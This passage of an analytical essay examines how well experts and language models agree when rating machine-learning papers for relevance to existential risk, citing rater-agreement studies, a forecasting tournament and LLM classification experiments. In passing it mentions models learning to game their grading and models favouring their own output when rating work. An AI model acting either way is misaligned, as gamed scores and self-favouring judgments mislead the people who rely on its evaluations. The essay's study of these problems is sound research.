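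Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, but "good" overstates a correlation of 0.22. The result for accepted papers may understate the reviewers' ability to identify good papers, because those papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation.

Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact. These answers predicted the citations of accepted papers slightly better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. But the correlation between the two committees' answers was only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the quality scores. Some of this gap may come from the format, since the impact question had two answers and the quality scale had ten. Still, the gap suggests that reviewers agree less about a paper's future influence than about its quality,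 and anyone judging existential relevance has to predict influence.

Ratings of individual criticisms follow a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist rated the same criticisms for 27 of the papers, and the two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. For the 743 criticisms that went on to the next question, they agreed only 60% of the time on whether the criticism was significant, marginally significant or not significant (kappa = 0.31).

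Kappa was no better for correctness, at 0.28, but the scientists considered most criticisms correct, and kappa can be misleadingly low when verdicts are lopsided, as Kowalska and colleagues found with the dogs. On Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided verdicts, agreement was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The scientists were rating points in reviews instead of whole papers, but deciding whether a flaw matters is a lot like deciding whether a contribution matters, and they were experts in the relevant subfields.

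Two other results concern whole papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to compare pairs of papers, and independent reviewers were consistent 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people rated how relevant 280 papers were to a literature review, and their kappa was also 0.31. So many of these kappas are close to 0.3 partly by coincidence, since kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, but none of the results suggests that experts agree closely about what matters.

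### Why existential relevance should be harder

No published study appears to measure how often experts agree on a machine-learning paper's relevance to existential risk. The 2025 survey covered research areas, and Sempere's second experiment covered nine grants.

Judges of existential relevance can agree on every fact about two papers and still rank them in opposite orders, because they have different threat models. Reviewers of ordinary papers may disagree about whether a method is original, but they share at least some standards, such as that an incorrect proof is bad.

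Suppose one paper presents the imaginary deception detector, which would prevent 2% of the catastrophes that deceptive AI would otherwise cause. Another presents a filter that removes knowledge about weapons from a model and would prevent 2% of the catastrophes caused by terrorists. Carla and Dev accept both figures. Carla thinks the total risk from AI is 10%, with four fifths of it coming from deception and the rest from terrorists. Dev thinks the total is 1%, with four fifths of it coming from terrorists and the rest from deception.

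| Paper | Reduction in risk, according to Carla | Reduction in risk, according to Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10% × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.16 percentage points | 1% × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 percentage points |
| Filter | 10% × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.04 percentage points | 1% × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 percentage points |

If Carla persuaded Dev that the total risk was 10%, both of Dev's figures would rise tenfold, but Dev would still prefer the filter. The total affects whether a paper passes a fixed threshold, but Carla and Dev would have to agree on where the risk comes from to agree on which paper is better.

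### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people could resolve such disagreements by talking. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and the rest "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts. From June to October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their arguments, with prizes for good ones.

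This tournament produced the median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports medians of 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds during the discussions, even among the most active participants, and the two groups were furthest apart on AI. The format may be part of the reason. In the comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. Another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. The groups also differed in more than expertise. A reader quoted the tournament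 report's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Some of the gap came from disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after such AI existed.

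Hadshar reports that participants disagreed about whether AI would have a practical way to kill everyone, including people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to, and whether people would put it in charge of critical systems. Each answer affects the value of particular papers. For example, a deception detector is worth less to someone who thinks governments will keep AI away from critical systems.

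The two groups in the tournament agreed on which risk most deserved extra resources, even though their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers between different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Open Philanthropy called the tournament the best recent challenge to its view of AI and awarded the institute $75,000. In the same announcement, it named the winners of a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, which had drawn 135 entries. It said it could easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably choosing different winners.

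### Track records and current opinion

The two groups' forecasting records do not clearly favour either one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 questions whose answers were known and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Experts did better on four results on AI benchmarks, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. A participant's accuracy had no clear relation to their estimate of existential risk.

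Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts also found that AI experts predicted the speed of progress better than superforecasters and the public, who underestimated it the most. The experts were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. However, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecasts of that year's benchmark results were mostly close.

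These results are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. They are a weaker reason to distrust them about extinction, because the superforecasters' median estimate was still only 1% when they assumed that very advanced AI would exist by 2070. Familiarity with the arguments may matter more than a forecasting record. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about a catastrophe. This is also hard to interpret, because reading about the risk may have convinced the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it.

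Well-informed people still disagreed widely in late 2026. In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

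Todd's results don't refute this position, which already allows for rapid progress. The revenue figures do suggest, though, that customers have been adopting AI quickly. The absence of a takeover so far is also weak evidence against Christiano, because his warning is about the next three years. A judge who shared Christiano's view would presumably give high marks to a paper on catching models that game their grading. One who agreed with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan might prefer a paper that helps hospitals recover from cyberattacks.

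### What would raise agreement

Judges agree much more when the questions are narrow. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), 32 annotators classified 824 papers on protecting AI systems that look things up in documents. Their kappa for the main outcome each study measured was 0.87. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers coded reports on how AI models affect society. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.75 for reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for later ones.

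These annotators were mostly identifying what a document contained. A rubric could ask similarly factual questions, such as whether a deception detector worked on a model it was not trained on, or whether any company had adopted it. People could still disagree about how to combine the answers. For conferences, Cortes and Lawrence suggest addressing this by having reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and letting the committee decide how to combine the scores.

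A stated threat model would help with the disagreement between Carla and Dev. They could rate both papers twice, first assuming that deceptive AI is the main danger and then assuming that terrorists are. They might agree on both sets of ratings, and a funder could then decide how much weight to give each danger. Everyone also needs to be asked the question in the same format. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

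Using more judges helps too, and a standard formula shows by how much:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. Huang calculates that this implies a correlation of about 0.26 between any two judges' ratings if each committee had four reviewers. At that level, the average of four judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.58, eight judges reach 0.74 and sixteen reach 0.85, so each doubling helps less.

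The formula assumes that judges form their opinions independently. Reviewers who discuss a paper may move towards one another without getting closer to what another committee would have decided, so a funder should collect ratings before the judges talk. Some evidence also suggests that averaging improves accuracy. On the tournament's 38 scored questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation better than individual forecasts.

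Calibration examples are the hardest of these methods to transfer to judging existential relevance. *Protection Is Not One Event* required its annotators to score at least 95% on a 100-item test before they started, and all 32 passed. The test was possible because its items had correct answers. Nobody has an answer key for existential relevance, so a test would teach judges to reproduce the opinions of its writers.

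Researchers could test which of these methods works with a fairly small study. In the study of literature reviews, 280 papers and two raters were enough to estimate kappa with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.39. A similar study of existential relevance could include ordinary machine-learning papers as well as safety papers, and give a randomly chosen half of the judges a fixed threat model. If those judges agreed much more than the rest, differences in threat models would be a major cause of the disagreement.

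### When agreement would mislead

Even very high agreement in such a study would not show that the judges were right, because they could all be making the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence argue that it may be better for judges to make different mistakes, because then no type of paper is certain to fail everywhere. If every funder trained its judges on the same threat model, they would all reject a researcher working on a danger outside it.

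The tournament's organisers faced this problem when they had to reward forecasts for 2050 and 2100, whose outcomes nobody would know for decades. They instead scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Participants with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, which might mean the lower estimates are more accurate. But superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known what their colleagues would say.

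## Language models as raters of safety papers

Asking several experts to rate hundreds of papers is slow and expensive. A language model can read and judge a paper in seconds, so some people have tried using models as raters.

### Ten papers from a safety programme

The most direct attempt was a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026. *Does research from matsprogram.org/research aim to help reduce P(doom)?* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to assess ten papers from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Gemini had to say whether each paper aimed to help reduce existential risks from highly capable AI, and whether it aimed to stay relevant for strong superintelligence. Each paper got a new conversation, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

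Gemini answered "yes" to the question about existential risk for all ten papers. It also answered "yes" to the question about superintelligence for nine of them, once with caveats. The exception was a benchmark that tests whether models can correctly answer questions about themselves and their situation, such as whether someone is testing them. The main reason Gemini gave was that a superintelligence would easily score 100%.

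That reason is about how long the benchmark will be useful, not its purpose. Gemini's response to a paper on finding hidden objectives in models included the caveat that some of the techniques might stop working on more advanced systems, but its answer was still "yes" because the general goal would matter for superintelligence. The same reasoning could apply to measuring what models know about their situation, so the only "no" may reflect a different reading of the question more than a difference between the papers.

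These answers distinguish so little between the papers partly because the questions are about the papers' aims. One of the ten papers, *How to Catch an AI Liar*, presents a real deception detector, which works by asking a model questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The paper expresses the hope that ambiguous questions, which have no obviously correct answer, would also work on more capable models. Gemini reported this hope and answered "yes". To judge whether the paper reduces existential risk, Gemini would have had to consider whether a superintelligent liar could work out how an honest model would answer.

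Gemini also relied heavily on how authors described their own work. It used the word "explicitly" in its answers about all ten papers, each time to refer to something in the paper's own text. For a paper on training models with user feedback, it cited no statement about existential risk and instead made the connection itself, on the grounds that deception is a core problem in AI safety. The critic of x-risk sheets pointed out that one can make such a connection for almost any AI paper.

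All ten papers came from a safety programme, so the experiment couldn't show whether Gemini would recognise an irrelevant one. Gemini's answers about existential risk were all "yes". If a second rater had also said "yes" every time, chance agreement would have been 100%, and kappa would have been undefined (0/0).

### Sorting thousands of papers

Researchers have used models to classify much larger and more varied sets of papers, but to answer different questions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 conference papers and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of their keywords. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select, from titles and abstracts, 6,442 papers whose main topic was safety or ethics.

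Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two people, and agreement of 0.91 and 0.94 between each person and the model. The 0.925 is probably the share of matching verdicts rather than a kappa, because it equals 111/120 and they give 111 as the number of examples. If the verdicts were split in the same proportions as the filter's verdicts overall, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

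This shows that people and a model can agree on a paper's topic. The prompt's example of a safety paper was a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content. Such a paper would count even if it had no bearing on human extinction. Roytburg and Miller then reused their keywords to label the remaining papers as safety, ethics or mixed. The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", so authors could change their paper's label by editing a few words in the abstract.

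Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to examine whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. The study covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A DeepSeek model first sorted them by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second DeepSeek model then assessed the 8,374 safety and ethics papers, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central the concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal, and the study excluded papers that scored 1. Screening first cost about 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper.

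Silva and Oduro checked the labels by repeating both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family, and found that agreement varied by question.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the paper about safety or ethics? | 98% | 0.89 |
| Does it name Black communities? | 100% (rounded) | 0.91 |
| Does it mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups? | 85% | 0.70 |
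| Is safety or ethics at least as important as its other goals? | 85% | 0.46 |

The last question most resembles the one about existential risk in the MATS experiment, because both concern what the authors were trying to achieve. The low kappa is partly due to lopsided verdicts, since 77% of the papers passed, and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79. But the published figures also imply that Gemma was more lenient and would have passed about 90% of the papers. The two models agreed on about 90% of passes but only a little over half of rejections, so a funder using such a rater to remove irrelevant papers would get quite different results depending on the model.

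One of the study's authors also labelled every paper on which the models disagreed about an important question. On the question about goals, this person agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that Gemma was too lenient. But the check would miss any paper on which both models made the same mistake, and it relied on one person who already knew the study's definitions. Silva and Oduro do not report what happened when the same model rated a paper twice, which would have been useful because the study used a setting at which a model's answers can vary between runs.

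The definition of safety seems to matter more than the choice of model. Silva and Oduro counted research as safety if it addressed dangers from highly capable systems, such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and they put general reliability in a separate class. Their collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Under their narrower definition, they classed only 27.3% of these as safety, with 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so differences between the models probably explain only a small part of the disagreement over safety.

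Even the narrower class is a poor guide to existential relevance. It includes research on how models work internally, even when that research uses toy models. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of its 2,182 papers. Only 28 papers have control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk as their main topic. Silva and Oduro conclude that catastrophic risks are almost absent from published safety research. That may be too strong, because each paper was counted under only one main topic, and an interpretability paper can be about detecting deception. The study also left out workshops and preprints, where much of the work on these risks appears.

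Another way to find safety papers is by who wrote them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected most of their 1,780 safety papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, then excluded any that didn't focus on AI safety. This method depends less on the vocabulary of abstracts, but it would miss a relevant paper by someone outside these groups.

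### People and models rating relevance

None of these studies compared people's ratings of relevance with a model's. *Writing literature reviews with AI* did, though its subject was how food systems become more sustainable. Its two human raters agreed more with each other (kappa 0.31) than with the models. Kappa was −0.008 between one person and ChatGPT, and 0.172 between the other person and Claude.

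The two people also chose the 31 papers they considered most relevant, and only six of these were in Claude's top 31. Two random selections of 31 from the 280 papers would share between three and four on average, so Claude did only slightly better than chance. The models' ratings also varied about 19% less than the people's, which makes them less useful for choosing a few papers from a long list.

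The researchers suspect that Claude favoured papers that represented mainstream views, while the human raters looked for papers that added something. If so, the same tendency could lead a model judging existential relevance to overlook unusual work on a danger that few researchers take seriously.

These numbers have limitations. Two raters who disagree with each other can't both agree closely with the same model. The human raters also didn't read every paper, and sometimes relied on an abstract and an AI-written summary. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that a model's relevance ratings may not match an expert's even when its explanations sound sensible.

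### What AI reviewers can check

Models may be more useful for checking that a paper's result is true, which is the first step in the chain from a paper to a lower risk. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then had AI systems review the papers. The errors ranged from typos to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. The table shows the share of the astrophysics errors that three models found when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given 978 lines of instructions.

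| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The MATS experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with a very short prompt. Detailed instructions tripled the share of errors Gemini found, so a careful rubric might also improve its ratings of relevance. But GPT-5.5 found far more errors than Gemini with either prompt, and detailed instructions barely changed how many it found.

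Tools helped with some errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, uses algebra software, runs code and reads cited papers. It found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. It was especially good at catching misrepresented citations, although on machine-learning papers it did no better at this than the best single models. Most of the tested systems rarely raised false alarms on papers without planted errors.

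Zubeldia and colleagues left out significance and novelty because they are harder to quantify. The results therefore support using AI to check proofs, figures and citations before experts discuss whether a paper matters.

### Models judging their own work

A model's preference for its own output could also distort its ratings. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse.

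Epoch AI found a similar problem when it tested models on its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, judged by the standards expected of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work and struggled to pick out the key findings.

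Both weaknesses matter for rating safety papers, because a rater has to pick out what is important in a paper and, in 2026, may be rating something that the same model helped to write. For example, if Claude compared human researchers' alignment methods with the ones that Anthropic's AI agents developed, it might favour the agents' methods for reasons other than their quality. Using a rater from another company would probably help, though models trained on similar data may share some preferences.

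### A test that could separate papers

To test whether a model can judge existential relevance, researchers would need papers that ought to fail. They could take 100 safety papers and 100 papers that mainly advance capabilities, all published after the model's training data ends so that it can't recognise them. They would prepare three versions of each paper: the original, one without the authors' names and statements about why the work matters, and one with an added paragraph claiming that the work reduces existential risk.

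The table shows invented results for a model that relies heavily on framing.

| Papers rated relevant | Original | Framing removed | Claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safety papers | 95 | 70 | 96 |
| 100 capability papers | 10 | 12 | 55 |

The added paragraph changes the model's verdict on 45 capability papers, even though the research is the same. We would miss this if we saw only the originals, on which the model looks excellent. The fall from 95 to 70 is harder to interpret, because removing the framing may also remove a good argument. For instance, a theorem about AI agents might look irrelevant to anyone who didn't know what it was for.

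The model should rate each version several times in separate conversations. If three of five ratings are "yes", a single rating is not much better than a coin toss. The questions should be about effects, such as whether a developer would adopt the method and which danger it would then reduce, because the model would answer questions about aims by just repeating the paper's introduction.

Several experts with different threat models should rate the same papers independently, with each expert seeing only one version of a paper. Researchers could then compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another, and report agreement on "no" separately. A model that matched each expert about as well as they matched one another would be a reasonable substitute for one of them on a panel, provided the added paragraph did not sway its ratings.

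Nobody appears to have run this test. Most of the cost would be the experts' time. At 15 minutes per paper, five experts would need 250 hours in total to rate all 200. But the comparison between the three versions needs no experts, so a small team could do that part first, at fairly low cost, to find out how easily an author could get a "yes" from the model through persuasive writing.
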